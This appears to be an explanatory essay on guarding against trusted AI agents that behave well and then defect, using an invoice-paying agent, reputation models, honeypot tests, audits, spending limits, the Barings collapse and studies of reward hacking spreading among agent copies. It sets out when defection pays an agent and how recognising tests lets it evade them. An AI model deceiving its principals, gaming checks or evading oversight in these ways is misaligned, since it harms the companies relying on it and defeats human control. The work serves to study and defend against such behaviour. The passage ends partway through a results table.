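# Limited stakes and hidden tests as defences against trusted AI systems that wait to defect

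## Why a good record does not show what a system will do when more is at stake

A trusted AI system is one that people allow to act without checking each of its actions in advance. This saves a lot of work but also gives the system chances to do harm. One worry is that a system might behave well while little is at stake, then betray the people relying on it once a betrayal is worth enough. One defence is to keep the payoff of any single betrayal small. Another is to mix staged opportunities for betrayal with real ones, so that the system cannot tell which are real. Banks, police forces and regulators used versions of both defences on people long before anyone applied them to AI.

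Suppose an AI agent has paid several thousand of a company's invoices, mostly for a few hundred dollars each, and has always sent the right amount to the right supplier. The company is about to give it the main account, from which a single transfer could move millions. The company is the principal, the party that trusts the agent and sets the limits and tests. A defection is an act by the agent that betrays the company's interests, such as sending money to an account of its own choosing.

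The record is good evidence of competence. An agent that misread currencies or paid bills twice would probably have done so somewhere in several thousand invoices, because such mistakes are as likely on small payments as on large ones. Dishonesty is less likely to show on small payments. An agent that wanted to steal would have had little to gain from a $300 invoice and a lot to lose, since one discovered theft would end its access to everything else, so it would have paid the invoice just as an honest agent would.

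Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact. Let T be the probability the company gives to the agent being trustworthy, and q the probability that an untrustworthy agent would have behaved well on the same occasion. After one correct payment,

new T = T / (T + (1 − T) × q).

Suppose the company starts with T at 50%. If an untrustworthy agent would steal from one invoice in a hundred, q is 0.99, and a thousand correct payments raise T to about 99.996%. But if it would wait for something bigger, q is 1, and the same record leaves T at 50%. If the company thinks half of all untrustworthy agents are hasty and half are patient, the record nearly rules out the hasty ones, and T rises to about two thirds. More small invoices will not raise T further.

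### Friends, and enemies who wait

Economists have studied this problem between people since the 1980s. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone who must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are unknown and who can show reliability only through actions. In the version that later writers cite most, one player (the sender) repeatedly learns something the other (the receiver) needs to know, and reports it. The sender may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are sharply opposed to the receiver's. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), who review this work in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, explain that the enemy first builds a reputation as a friend and then times its deceit for the largest gain. Because a friend never lies, a single discovered lie gives the enemy away, so the enemy waits until the gain is large enough to justify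 the risk of exposure.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a five-round example small enough to check by hand. In each round, a board has to fill a post. One candidate is safe and worth 0.5 to the board, and the other is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he does not. The board thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the second candidate is the good type, who always follows the policy. The bad type earns 3 in a round if he holds the post and does not follow the policy, 2 if he holds it and does, and 1 if the board passes him over and he does as he likes. If there were only one round, the board would choose the safe candidate, because the other's expected value would be 1/3, which is less than 0.5.

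Over five rounds the board does better to hire the risky candidate, who behaves well for the first three rounds whichever type he is. A bad type who betrayed the board immediately would earn 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in total, while waiting earns him 10 on average. The board's trust stays at 1/3 during the first three rounds because both types act the same way. In the fourth round a bad type betrays the board half the time, so good conduct is evidence that the candidate is the good type, and it raises trust to (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. Trust is therefore highest just before the fifth round, when a bad type has no future rounds to protect and is certain to betray the board if it hires him again.

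The board in the example is not foolish. For three rounds it gets 1 instead of 0.5, even though the candidate is probably an enemy. Sobel likewise thought his theory justified long-term arrangements without binding contracts. A patient enemy does useful work while it waits, and the invoice agent's several thousand correct payments were worth having even if its motives are bad. But it would be a mistake to treat them as a forecast of what the agent will do with the main account.

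In Salonen and Wiberg's model, every round matters equally. When some rounds matter more than others, the prospect of a high-stakes round later can itself produce good behaviour now. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a decision-maker who may secretly be biased and who depends on an adviser for information. If enough of the stakes lie in the future, a biased decision-maker acts against her immediate interest to appear unbiased, so that she will have good information for the big decisions later. How fast a principal can safely raise the stakes therefore depends partly on what a defector would gain by waiting. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find a similar pattern in espionage, where a spy avoids acting on what it knows in order to seem ignorant, and its target grows careless.

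This can happen even when the number of rounds is unlimited. Mathevet and colleagues study a sender who reports indefinitely to a public that is unsure whether he is the fairly honest type he appears to be. Once his reputation is very high, he lies whenever a lie is useful, and the public goes on believing him. They call this cashing in. At lower levels of reputation he mixes truth and lies, and in nearly all their computations he becomes less likely to tell the truth as his reputation improves. Unlike in Sobel's model, one lie does not expose him, because the type he imitates also lies now and then. Even so, the result counts against the intuition that the most trusted party has the most reason to stay honest.

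### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the AI version of this behaviour in 2014 and called it the treacherous turn. He was criticising a safety plan in which developers would keep a very capable AI in a closed test environment, watch how it behaved, and release it if it proved cooperative. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes his argument that good behaviour in confinement serves friendly and unfriendly systems equally well, since both would have reason to seek release. An unfriendly system intelligent enough to see this would cooperate until cooperation stopped being useful.

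Bostrom's scenario goes further than Sobel's model in two respects. First, the system grows more capable over time, which makes it better at working out what its overseers want to see. Its conduct would improve as it became more dangerous, so even an encouraging trend would be misleading. Second, it might end up too strong for anyone to correct. Sobel's enemy always loses its credibility when it lies, whereas Bostrom's system strikes once its overseers can no longer penalise it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, explains that such a system has a practical reason to wait, because people control whether it stays in use and would modify it or shut it down if it revealed conflicting goals early.

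The argument applies to the invoice agent even if it is not a superintelligence. The agent needs only goals that conflict with the company's, enough understanding to see that theft has consequences, and an opportunity to steal. Whether ordinary training produces such systems is a separate question, and one early attempt to find out did not produce any. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden behaviours in AI systems, describes agents that learned by trial and error in simple simulated environments. A signal or another agent stood in for the human observer, and the evaluators set the rewards so that a treacherous turn would increase an agent's reward. No agent learned to make such a turn this way. The evaluators could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training data or having an agent imitate examples, so a trained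 network can clearly carry it. Its failure to arise in toy environments is weak evidence about systems that can reason in words about who is watching them.

### When defecting pays

If a record cannot establish what kind of agent the company has, the company can try to create conditions in which even a bad agent behaves well. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) uses "reputation" for the belief that someone has a trait, such as honesty, and "trust" for the expectation that someone will do something because cheating would lose them future dealings. Both defences rely on trust in this sense, so they can work on an agent whose motives remain unknown.

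In Cabral's simplest case, a seller charges 1 for a product that costs e to make properly. Honest trade earns 1 − e in every period. Cheating earns the full 1 once, after which buyers stay away for good. If the seller values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, honest trade is worth (1 − e) / (1 − δ) in total, and the seller stays honest as long as that is at least 1. With e at 0.4 and δ at 0.9, honest trade is worth 6, so the seller would not give it up to gain 1. The same seller would cheat for a one-time gain of 7.

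He also shows that trust has to hold in the most tempting period, not just the average one. Suppose a borrower can either run off with a loan worth 1 or repay it and keep the profit from investing it. If the profit is always 0.4, the borrower repays so long as δ is at least 0.60. If the profit swings between 0.2 and 0.6 with the same average, δ must be at least 0.67, because the borrower also has to resist running off in the lean periods, when it is more attractive.

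For an AI agent, the same comparison needs three quantities. The gain, G, is what the agent gets from one undetected defection, measured on its own scale of values. The loss, L, is what it loses on that scale if the principal catches it, for instance because the company retrains it or shuts it down. Exposure is the most damage the principal can suffer before it notices a defection and stops it. Gain and exposure need not be proportional. An agent might highly value something that does the company little harm, or do enormous damage for a trivial benefit. Exposure can also exceed the limit on a single payment. If that limit is $10,000 and the agent can make forty payments between checks, the company's exposure is $400,000.

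Let c be the chance, as the system sees it, that the principal will catch a defection on a given occasion, and assume that a system that gets caught keeps nothing. Defecting then pays when

(1 − c) × G > c × L.

The left side is the expected gain from defecting and the right side is the expected loss. A principal can reduce the expected gain by limiting how much the system can get from one defection. It can also raise c by hiding which occasions are real, so that any opportunity to defect might be a test. A larger L would also help, but L depends on how much the system cares about its own future, which a principal may have little influence over. L is very small for a system that expects to be replaced next week. In Bostrom's scenario, G is enormous and the expected loss has fallen to almost nothing.

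### Tests and audits

A principal can raise c with tests and audits. A test is a staged chance to defect without doing real harm. Writers on AI often call this a honeypot, and police call it a sting. The company might send the agent an invoice from an invented supplier, with an easy way to divert the money into an account that the company controls. An audit checks afterwards what the system did on a real occasion. The company might pick fifty of last month's payments at random and telephone the suppliers.

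Honeypot tests and random audits have different weaknesses. A defection in a test does the principal no harm and leaves little doubt about what happened, but the test is useful only if the agent believes it is real. An audit avoids this problem because it examines a real occasion, but it comes after the damage. If the agent has already used the money, catching it imposes a loss on the agent without taking back its gain. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI systems safely even when those systems may be untrustworthy, use both methods.

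As an invented example, suppose L is 50, the company audits one real payment in five, and an audit always finds a theft. The company then adds tests, which make up 15% of the occasions that look important. This fraction is the test share, h. The chance of getting caught is now 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.32.

| Occasion | G | c | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does defecting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
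| Small invoice, audits only | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 10 | No |
| Main account without a limit, audits only | 1,000 | 0.20 | 800 | 10 | Yes |
| Main account with a limit, audits only | 20 | 0.20 | 16 | 10 | Yes |
| Main account with a limit, audits and hidden tests | 20 | 0.32 | 13.6 | 16 | No |
| The same, but the agent can recognise the tests | 20 | 0.20 | 16 | 10 | Yes |

The first two rows describe the same agent with the same values, but it behaves honestly in one and steals in the other. Neither defence is enough by itself in this example. With only the limit, the agent still expects to gain by defecting, and without a limit the company would have to catch more than 95% of attempts. In practice the company would not know G or L, which exist only on the agent's scale, so it would have to leave a wide margin for error.

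The last row depends on situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. An agent that can read the company's payment rules may know its own limit and when that limit is due to rise, and so whether waiting is worthwhile. It may also know that the company runs tests, and roughly how often. This can help the company, because tests can deter an agent only if it knows they might happen. But an agent that can recognise the invented supplier will pass the test and treat every other occasion as real. Its chance of getting caught on those occasions then falls back to the audit rate, whatever share of occasions the company has staged. Current models have some ability to recognise tests. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites an assessment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time.

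## Limiting what a single betrayal can gain or damage

A spending limit works even against an agent that can recognise every test. It also requires less knowledge than a deterrent, because the company does not have to guess G or L. The company can calculate its exposure in dollars from its own rules, without knowing anything about the agent's motives.

### Working out the exposure

The company starts by listing everything the agent is able to do, which may be much more than its job requires. An agent that pays invoices might also have access to supplier records, a mailbox and the payroll file. For each act, the company estimates the worst that could happen before somebody noticed and stopped it. It estimates the agent's possible gain separately, so that the list is not confined to theft. Part of the list might look like this:

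| Act | What the agent might gain | The worst the company might suffer | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Money in an account of its choosing | The loss of every payment until someone notices | A ceiling on each payment and on the daily total |
| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments to that supplier | The loss of those payments until the supplier complains | A person confirms the change by telephone |
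| Withhold a payment | Probably nothing | An important supplier stops delivering | A separate system lists overdue bills |
| Copy the payroll file | Information it could use or pass on | A disclosure that nobody can reverse | No access to the file |
| Delete payment records | A lower chance of getting caught | Losses that nobody can trace | Records that the agent cannot alter |

The company can cap the size of each act and how often the agent performs it. It can narrow the scope, for instance to suppliers that a person has approved. It can also make acts easier to reverse, for example by having the bank hold each payment for a day.

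Suppose the company lets the agent pay up to $5,000 at a time and make 200 payments a day, and its checks take three days to reveal a theft. The exposure is then

$5,000 × 200 × 3 = $3,000,000.

Adding a daily limit of $20,000 cuts this to $60,000, even though the limit on each payment stays the same. But if the daily limit resets at midnight and detection takes a full 72 hours, a theft that starts on Monday evening can use up the allowances for Monday through Thursday, a total of $80,000. The company should also use the longest time that detection might take, not the average, because an agent that can choose when to steal would start just before a long holiday.

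A low exposure does not guarantee that the agent will be honest. In the earlier invented example, where L was 50 and audits caught one theft in five, stealing stops being worthwhile only when G falls below 12.5. An agent planning a series of thefts would compare the risk with the total it expected to take, not with a single payment. With the daily total in place, it could still make twelve thefts of $5,000 in three days. There is only about a 7% chance that the audits would miss all twelve, but if they caught any, it might be after the money had gone. If the agent cares about where the money ends up and not about what happens to itself afterwards, even near-certain detection might not deter it. The company would still lose no more than $60,000.

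### How banks limit their exposure

Banks have long set limits on borrowers and on their own staff. A credit limit caps what a borrower can owe, though some borrowers repay reliably until the bank raises the limit and then borrow the full amount. A position limit caps how much a trader can hold in one market. It can apply to the net position, which subtracts sales from purchases, or to the gross position, which adds the two together.

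Regulators also limit how much a bank can have at stake with any one borrower or other counterparty. Under the Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard, which applies to internationally active banks, that amount must stay within 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb its losses. The limit is 15% between banks that are important to the global financial system. These limits are meant to let a bank survive the sudden failure of any one counterparty, so they do not depend on how likely the bank thinks failure is. The company could set the agent's limits the same way, starting from a loss it could survive. If it could absorb a loss of $30,000 and needs three days to detect a theft, the daily total should be no more than $10,000.

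Two other controls make fraud harder to conceal. Under dual approval, a second person has to agree before a large payment goes out, so a thief needs either an accomplice or a convincing lie. Compulsory leave keeps employees away long enough that someone else has to do their work. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) calls for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds need the wrongdoer to be continually present. The absence should be long enough for pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor them. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be having a different system handle the invoices for two weeks. Another copy of the same agent would be a poor substitute, since it might continue any fraud the first had begun.

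### Barings: a limit that relied on the trader's own records

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses made by one trader, Nick Leeson. He ran its futures business in Singapore, where his main permitted strategy was to buy contracts on one exchange and sell matching ones on another for slightly more. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, explains that Barings put no limit on his gross positions because his purchases and sales should have cancelled out by the end of each day. He was not allowed to sell options, which can expose the seller to unlimited losses.

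A net position of zero is about as strict as a trading limit can be, but Leeson could hide breaches of it because he also ran the back office, which recorded and settled his trades. He put unauthorised trades in an account numbered 88888 and had a consultant remove it from the daily reports to London. On 24 February 1995, managers thought he had sold about 30,000 more contracts in Singapore than he had bought there, which would have offset his purchases in Japan. In fact he had bought about 22,000 more than he had sold. He also reported a profit of £28.5 million for 1994, a year in which he lost £185 million, and his superiors proposed a bonus of $720,000 for him.

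The losses built up unevenly. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that they stood at just over £200 million at the end of 1994, when the group's capital was about £350 million, so Barings might have survived if it had found them then. Two months later they had reached £827 million, and a quarter of the bank's eventual loss came on a single day. An estimate of the exposure based on Leeson's average daily loss would have been far too low.

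Barings had several chances to stop Leeson. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but that Barings had not acted on this. According to Hansard (1995), the record of the debate, he also said that the Bank of England had relaxed its usual rule on exposures above 25% of capital for Barings and had taken almost two years to reimpose it. The official inquiry could not tell whether that delay contributed to the collapse. In January 1995, the Singapore exchange complained of a shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888, which Leeson's colleagues had been unable to explain while he was away. His absence had exposed the problem, as compulsory leave is meant to do, but his local manager then let him draft the reply to the exchange.

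A limit on cash might have worked where the limit on positions failed, because London could count the money it sent without relying on any figure Leeson supplied. Leeson needed that money to cover his losses, and the bank sent it without any ceiling or independent check. By the end, it had sent Singapore twice the group's capital.

### Writing limits for AI agents

An AI agent that can edit the payment records, or the running total of what it has spent, is in the position Leeson was in. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a 2026 specification for purchases by AI agents, addresses this by putting the checks outside the agent. It classes an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker. The user approves a set of constraints on a screen that no language model controls, and payment companies then check each purchase against them. The checks must run in deterministic code,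 which is ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input, so the agent cannot get a purchase approved by persuasion.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user set a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, a list of allowed payees, a payment frequency and a range of dates. To enforce the budget, the checker must add each new request to what the agent has already spent and refuse any that would take the total over the limit. In one worked example, the agent can pay a single merchant up to $200, and its permission expires after an hour. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, from a banking standards group, gives a similar example in which a purchasing agent can spend up to £2,000 on office supplies, needs a person's approval above £500, and has a permission that lasts 24 hours.

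Small differences in the wording of a limit can greatly change the exposure. Dakota's *Networks & assets*, part of a payment company's documentation, compares a monthly limit of $10,000 across all payees with one of $10,000 for each payee. With three payees, the agent can spend $10,000 a month under the shared limit and $30,000 under the separate limits. Adding a fourth payee raises the total under separate limits to $40,000, even though each limit is still $10,000. If the agent can add payees, separate limits do not cap the total.

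Replacing a permission can also accidentally reset a spending limit. Dakota found that cancelling a permission and creating a new one gave the agent a fresh budget, because the new permission had no record of past spending. Dakota now lets customers amend a permission without resetting the count. If a customer raises a $10,000 limit to $20,000 after the agent has spent $9,000, the agent has $11,000 left.

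### When many copies act together

The same problem arises when the company runs several copies of the agent and gives each its own budget. With a daily limit of $20,000 per copy, fifty copies bring the exposure back up to $3 million. Whether this matters depends on how likely the copies are to defect together.

Suppose a company runs fifty copies, each with a 1% chance of defecting, and each defection costs $60,000. The expected loss is $30,000 whether or not the copies' behaviour is connected, so it doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. If each copy decides independently, the chance that five or more defect, costing at least $300,000, is about 1 in 7,000. If they always decide alike, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all fifty defect and the company loses $3 million.

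Under the Basel standard, a bank has to treat two borrowers as one counterparty if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. It then applies the 25% ceiling to their combined debts. Copies of an AI model seem at least as closely connected. They share their training, so a goal or flaw in one is probably present in all. If each has decided to wait for a certain kind of opportunity, they could all act at the same time without communicating.

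Copies can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no honest solution could pass it. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any task they could not complete.

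In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model, and planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, only the planted agents cheated, so some of the gap between 44% and 2% may reflect differences between the problems.

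Vaid's controlled comparisons are stronger evidence of influence. In one, Vaid showed agents a record of their teammates' work and varied the number of accepted cheats in it. A single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in the model from the network experiment, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

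These agents cheated to complete a task, so the study does not show that copies would join in a theft. Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the results are evidence against treating copies as independent risks, because a model's copies may nearly all behave well, as Claude's did, or nearly all behave badly once one of them has set an example.

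Signs of the same influence have also appeared outside experiments. Redwood Research quotes the reasoning of an agent involved in a 2026 cyberattack. The agent recognised that an action was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of this effect is still unclear, because the agents that came across others' misconduct had probably already started looking for ways to cheat.

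The simplest remedy is to give all the copies one shared budget. If fifty copies share a daily total of $20,000, the exposure is $60,000 again, however closely they coordinate. Dual approval also needs care, because a second copy of the agent may share the first one's flaws. A copy may still be a useful checker, since the reviewer that caught nearly every cheat in Vaid's experiment ran on the same model as the agents it was checking. But that reviewer was not trying to help them, whereas two copies with the same hidden goal might cooperate.

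### Low stakes and continual retraining

With tight enough limits, the company could approach what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where no handful of decisions matters much. In that setting, people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

He argues that developers then do not have to predict which situations will make the system behave badly, because they can train it on the decisions it actually faces. When circumstances change, it may behave badly for a while, but the developers see the results and retrain it on them, and its behaviour improves. Each bad decision does little harm, so the total harm during the period of adjustment is also small.

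Christiano also states this mathematically. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with what a well-aligned system would have achieved, to the order of

ρ × k × √T.

For the invoice agent without a daily total, ρ is $5,000. If retraining takes as long as detection, k is 600, so ρ × k is $3 million, the same as the exposure. Because of the square root, the loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions would allow only ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision would fall by a factor of ten.

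To get this result, Christiano measures the loss from each decision as if a well-aligned system took over immediately afterwards. These losses add up to the whole difference between the actual system and the aligned one, so training that reduces them one by one also reduces the total. Mathematicians have proved square-root bounds of this kind for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Neural networks are not convex, but he expects, without proving it, that something similar holds for them, because whatever makes training difficult should hold back an aligned network as much as an unaligned one.

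If the argument is right, it removes much of the threat from an AI system that waits to defect. In a low-stakes setting, the system has no large gain to wait for. If it defects for a small one, its developers can train against that example without having guessed its motives beforehand. But the guarantee holds only while the stakes stay low, because if a system behaves perfectly until the company raises its limits, developers will have had no bad behaviour to correct by retraining.

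The argument also needs some strong assumptions. The stakes have to be low for all AI systems combined, so that even a coordinated group could not quickly seize resources or corrupt the training process. Retraining has to change what the system does, not just teach it to hide misconduct. Vaid notes that models have learned to hide misconduct when developers penalised them for cheating. People must also be able to tell good decisions from bad ones, or they will train the system towards the wrong behaviour.

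Christiano himself raises an objection on this last point. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change would take thousands of days of tiny steps. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand what the steps were adding up to. He replies that the low-stakes setting was never meant to be safe on its own. He uses it to separate the problem of judging an AI's decisions correctly from the problem of preventing sudden catastrophes, so that researchers can work on the first by itself. This is a reasonable way to divide the research, but the company still has to judge what its agent does.

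The invoice agent could do this kind of harm without breaking any limit. Suppose it gradually moves orders to suppliers that charge 1% more than their rivals. If it spends $20,000 a day, the company loses about $200 a day, or $73,000 in a year, which is more than the $60,000 it could lose in a sudden theft. Every invoice is genuine and every payment correct, so checking payments one at a time would find nothing wrong. The three-day figure in the exposure calculation applies only to harms that the company's checks can detect. To catch a slow loss, the company would have to compare prices and spending over months, preferably using figures that the agent did not prepare.

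### What limits cost, and which acts they cannot make small

A limit stops legitimate payments as well as thefts. On an ordinary day, the agent might pay forty invoices of $300, and the $12,000 total is within the daily limit. If a hundred arrive on one day at the end of the month, $10,000 worth will have to wait or go to a person for approval. The company may not find out in time to pay the supplier, since Dakota warns that a scheduled payment over the limit may not be refused until the day it is due. Approving the exceptions also takes staff time, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them carefully.

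Faster detection can sometimes provide the same protection with less disruption. If the company found thefts within one day instead of three, it could raise the daily total to $60,000 without increasing its exposure, and the end-of-month invoices would all go through. Holding payments for a day before release does little harm when suppliers allow thirty days to pay. It would do much more harm in work such as securities trading, where a day's delay could make the transaction pointless.

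Some acts cannot be made small. An agent that has passed on the payroll file cannot take it back, and a rule that it may copy only one file does not help if that file contains everyone's details. Granting another system access, deleting the only copy of a record and signing a long contract can all do large, lasting harm in one step. So can selling an option with no cap on the loss, which is one reason a limit on the number of trades would not have been enough to contain Leeson. Advice is even harder to limit. If the finance director borrows $10 million because of the agent's cash forecast, the payment limits do not reduce the damage a false forecast could do.

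The company can keep such acts away from the agent or have a person approve each one in advance. Either way, the company gives up some of the work it wanted from the agent, and approval protects it only if the person can judge the act without relying on the agent's account. If the company lets the agent act alone, it has little control over how much the agent could gain by betraying it. It then has to rely on the agent's motives, or on the agent's belief that someone might be watching.

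## Raising the limit as trust grows

A daily limit of $10,000 keeps any theft within the $30,000 that the company could afford to lose, but people still have to make every large payment themselves, however well an honest agent has handled the small ones. If the company plans to raise the limit to $1 million after a clean year, a dishonest agent has a good reason to spend that year paying every bill correctly. So the company has to decide how fast the limit should rise and what should trigger each increase.

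Starting small means beginning a relationship with low stakes and raising them after good conduct. Managers do this with new employees, and banks with new borrowers. How fast the stakes rise mainly determines whether this exposes a bad partner early or just gives him something to wait for.

### A speed limit for trust

The economist Joel Watson (2002), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives and choose the stakes together. In the best arrangements, the stakes generally start low and grow, and bad partners quickly reveal themselves. Two good partners can build lasting cooperation this way, however pessimistic they are at first. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, use a related model to show why the low start is essential. If good agents were rare enough, a principal who could choose only between full trust and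 none would never trust anyone.

The model has one principal and one agent, like the company and its invoice agent. In each period, the principal sets a level of trust, a, which here is the agent's limit. The agent then cooperates or betrays. Cooperating for a period of length D gives the agent a payoff of aD, and the relationship continues. Betraying gives it a payoff of ax and ends the relationship. Only the agent knows x. If D is measured in years, one betrayal is worth as much to the agent as x years of honest work at the current limit. The agent discounts the future at a rate r, so a payoff one period away is worth δ = e^(−rD) times as much as the same payoff now.

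If the limit never changes, working honestly forever is worth aD / (1 − δ), which is close to a/r when periods are short. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that equals the value of ten years' honest work. An agent whose gain from betrayal, x, is less than this will stay honest, and Hua and Watson call it a good type. An agent with a higher x is a bad type and will eventually betray the principal, who can influence only the timing.

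The principal would usually like that to happen while the limit is low. Suppose the limit is a now and will be a′ in the next period. A bad agent that betrays now gets ax. If it works honestly for one more period and then betrays, it gets aD + δa′x. It therefore betrays now only if

ax ≥ aD + δa′x,

which rearranges to

a′ / a ≤ (x − D) / (δx).

As the periods get shorter, this becomes a limit on the growth rate:

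growth of the limit ≤ r − 1/x.

An agent that delays a betrayal by a year loses a fraction r of its value, because the proceeds come later. It gains a year of honest earnings, worth 1/x of the betrayal, and it also gains from any growth in the limit. If the two gains together exceed r, it waits.

With r at 10% a year and x at 20, the limit can grow by at most 5% a year. The company could raise its daily total from $10,000 to $10,500 after one year, and would need about fourteen years to double it. If it doubled the total after one year, the agent could gain the equivalent of about 37 years' work by waiting until then to steal, instead of 20 by stealing immediately.

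| Discount rate (r) | Value of a betrayal in years of work (x) | At a fixed limit | Fastest growth that does not reward waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | Stays honest | – |
| 10% | 20 | Betrays | 5% a year |
| 1% | 20 | Stays honest | – |
| 1% | 200 | Betrays | 0.5% a year |
| 50% | 5 | Betrays | 30% a year |
| 50% | 20 | Betrays | 45% a year |

A long probation does not solve this problem. Suppose the company holds the limit steady for three years and then multiplies it by ten. The agent with r at 10% and x at 20 can get about 151 years' worth of work by waiting for the rise, so the company learns nothing about that agent from three years without a defection.

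### Which agents wait, and for how long

How slowly the limit must grow to make a bad agent betray at once depends on the agent. Suppose bad agents have values of x between 12 and 30 and all discount at 10%. If the limit grows by less than 1.7% a year, all of them have a reason to betray at once. If it grows by more than 6.7% a year, they all wait until it stops rising. At 5%, those with an x above 20 betray at once and the others wait. Agents that are only slightly bad require the slowest growth, because they value their honest earnings nearly as much as the betrayal.

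Whether the principal should want early betrayals depends on how much a betrayal harms the principal compared with how much it benefits the agent. Hua and Watson find that if the harm is greater than the benefit to even the greediest agent, the best schedule for the principal makes every bad agent betray in the first period. If the harm is smaller than the benefit to even the least greedy bad agent, the principal does better to let all bad agents work honestly until the limit is near its maximum. An AI agent that could do enormous damage for a trivial benefit falls under the first case.

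Raising the limit slowly can make bad agents betray early. But once the first period passes without a betrayal, the principal is sure that the agent is good and wants to raise the limit to the maximum immediately. A bad agent that foresaw this would behave well in the first period and wait for the increase. The slow schedule works only if the agent believes that the principal will stick to it even after it seems unnecessary.

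Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the principal would never want to change partway through. Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) had applied the same requirement to a simpler model. In these schedules, the greediest agents betray first. The limit then grows more and more slowly, because the remaining bad agents are the most willing to wait. Eventually they have all betrayed, and the limit stays at its maximum.

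In one example using Hua and Watson's formula, bad agents are spread evenly between 12 and 30, the discount rate is 10%, and a betrayal loses the principal as much as a year of honest work brings in. If half of all agents are good, the principal starts at 47% of the maximum and takes about 19 years to reach it. If only a fifth are good, the principal starts at 17% and takes about 48 years. Hua and Watson point to venture capital as a real case that fits. Investors release money to a new firm in stages and, as the model predicts, start lower and go more slowly where the business is harder to judge.

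No company will wait 48 years to let an AI agent pay large invoices. It also couldn't calculate the right schedule, because it doesn't know r or x. The model also assumes that the principal notices every betrayal and that the gain rises in proportion to the limit. The model is useful in practice because it shows how hard the condition is to meet. Almost any schedule that a business would find useful raises the limit fast enough to reward an agent this patient for waiting.

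### A patient AI

Patience can make an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on what it values. Suppose the invoice agent values its continued operation and discounts the future at only 1% a year. If the limit stays fixed, a theft would have to be worth more than a hundred years of honest work to tempt it. If the agent didn't discount the future and expected to go on working indefinitely, no finite amount would tempt it to steal.

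If the agent places no value on honest work and cares only about the eventual betrayal, the term aD drops out of the comparison, and the agent betrays now only if the limit is growing no faster than the discount rate r. At a discount rate of 1%, an expected rise of 2% a year is enough to make it wait. If it does not discount at all, any expected rise is a reason to wait, so the company cannot get it to betray now by raising the limit more slowly.

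Raising the limit gradually will not show the company which of these two agents it has, but it can expose agents that are impatient, careless or confused about what they are allowed to do. Such agents may well be more common than patient schemers, and finding them at a limit of $10,000 is much better than at $1 million.

### What happens when people choose the stakes

Experiments with human players support part of this theory but also show that starting small has drawbacks. For *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) ran 48 laboratory sessions with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A sender chose whether to trust a receiver, who could then return the trust or default. The sender could choose no, low, medium or high trust in the gradual version, but only no trust or high trust in the all-or-nothing version. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so nobody knew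 which round would be the last.

In the basic game, a sender who trusted nobody earned 24 points a round. High trust earned the sender 56 if the receiver returned it and nothing if the receiver defaulted. Low trust earned the sender 32 if returned and 20 if not, so the sender risked much less. The receiver earned 42 by returning high trust and 80 by defaulting. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and the senders knew this.

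The researchers ran four pairs of games. They scored the two players' combined earnings on a scale where 0 is the result with no trust and 1 is the result with full cooperation.

| Game | Gradual | All-or-nothing | Effect of gradual trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 0.332 | 0.456 | Lower earnings |
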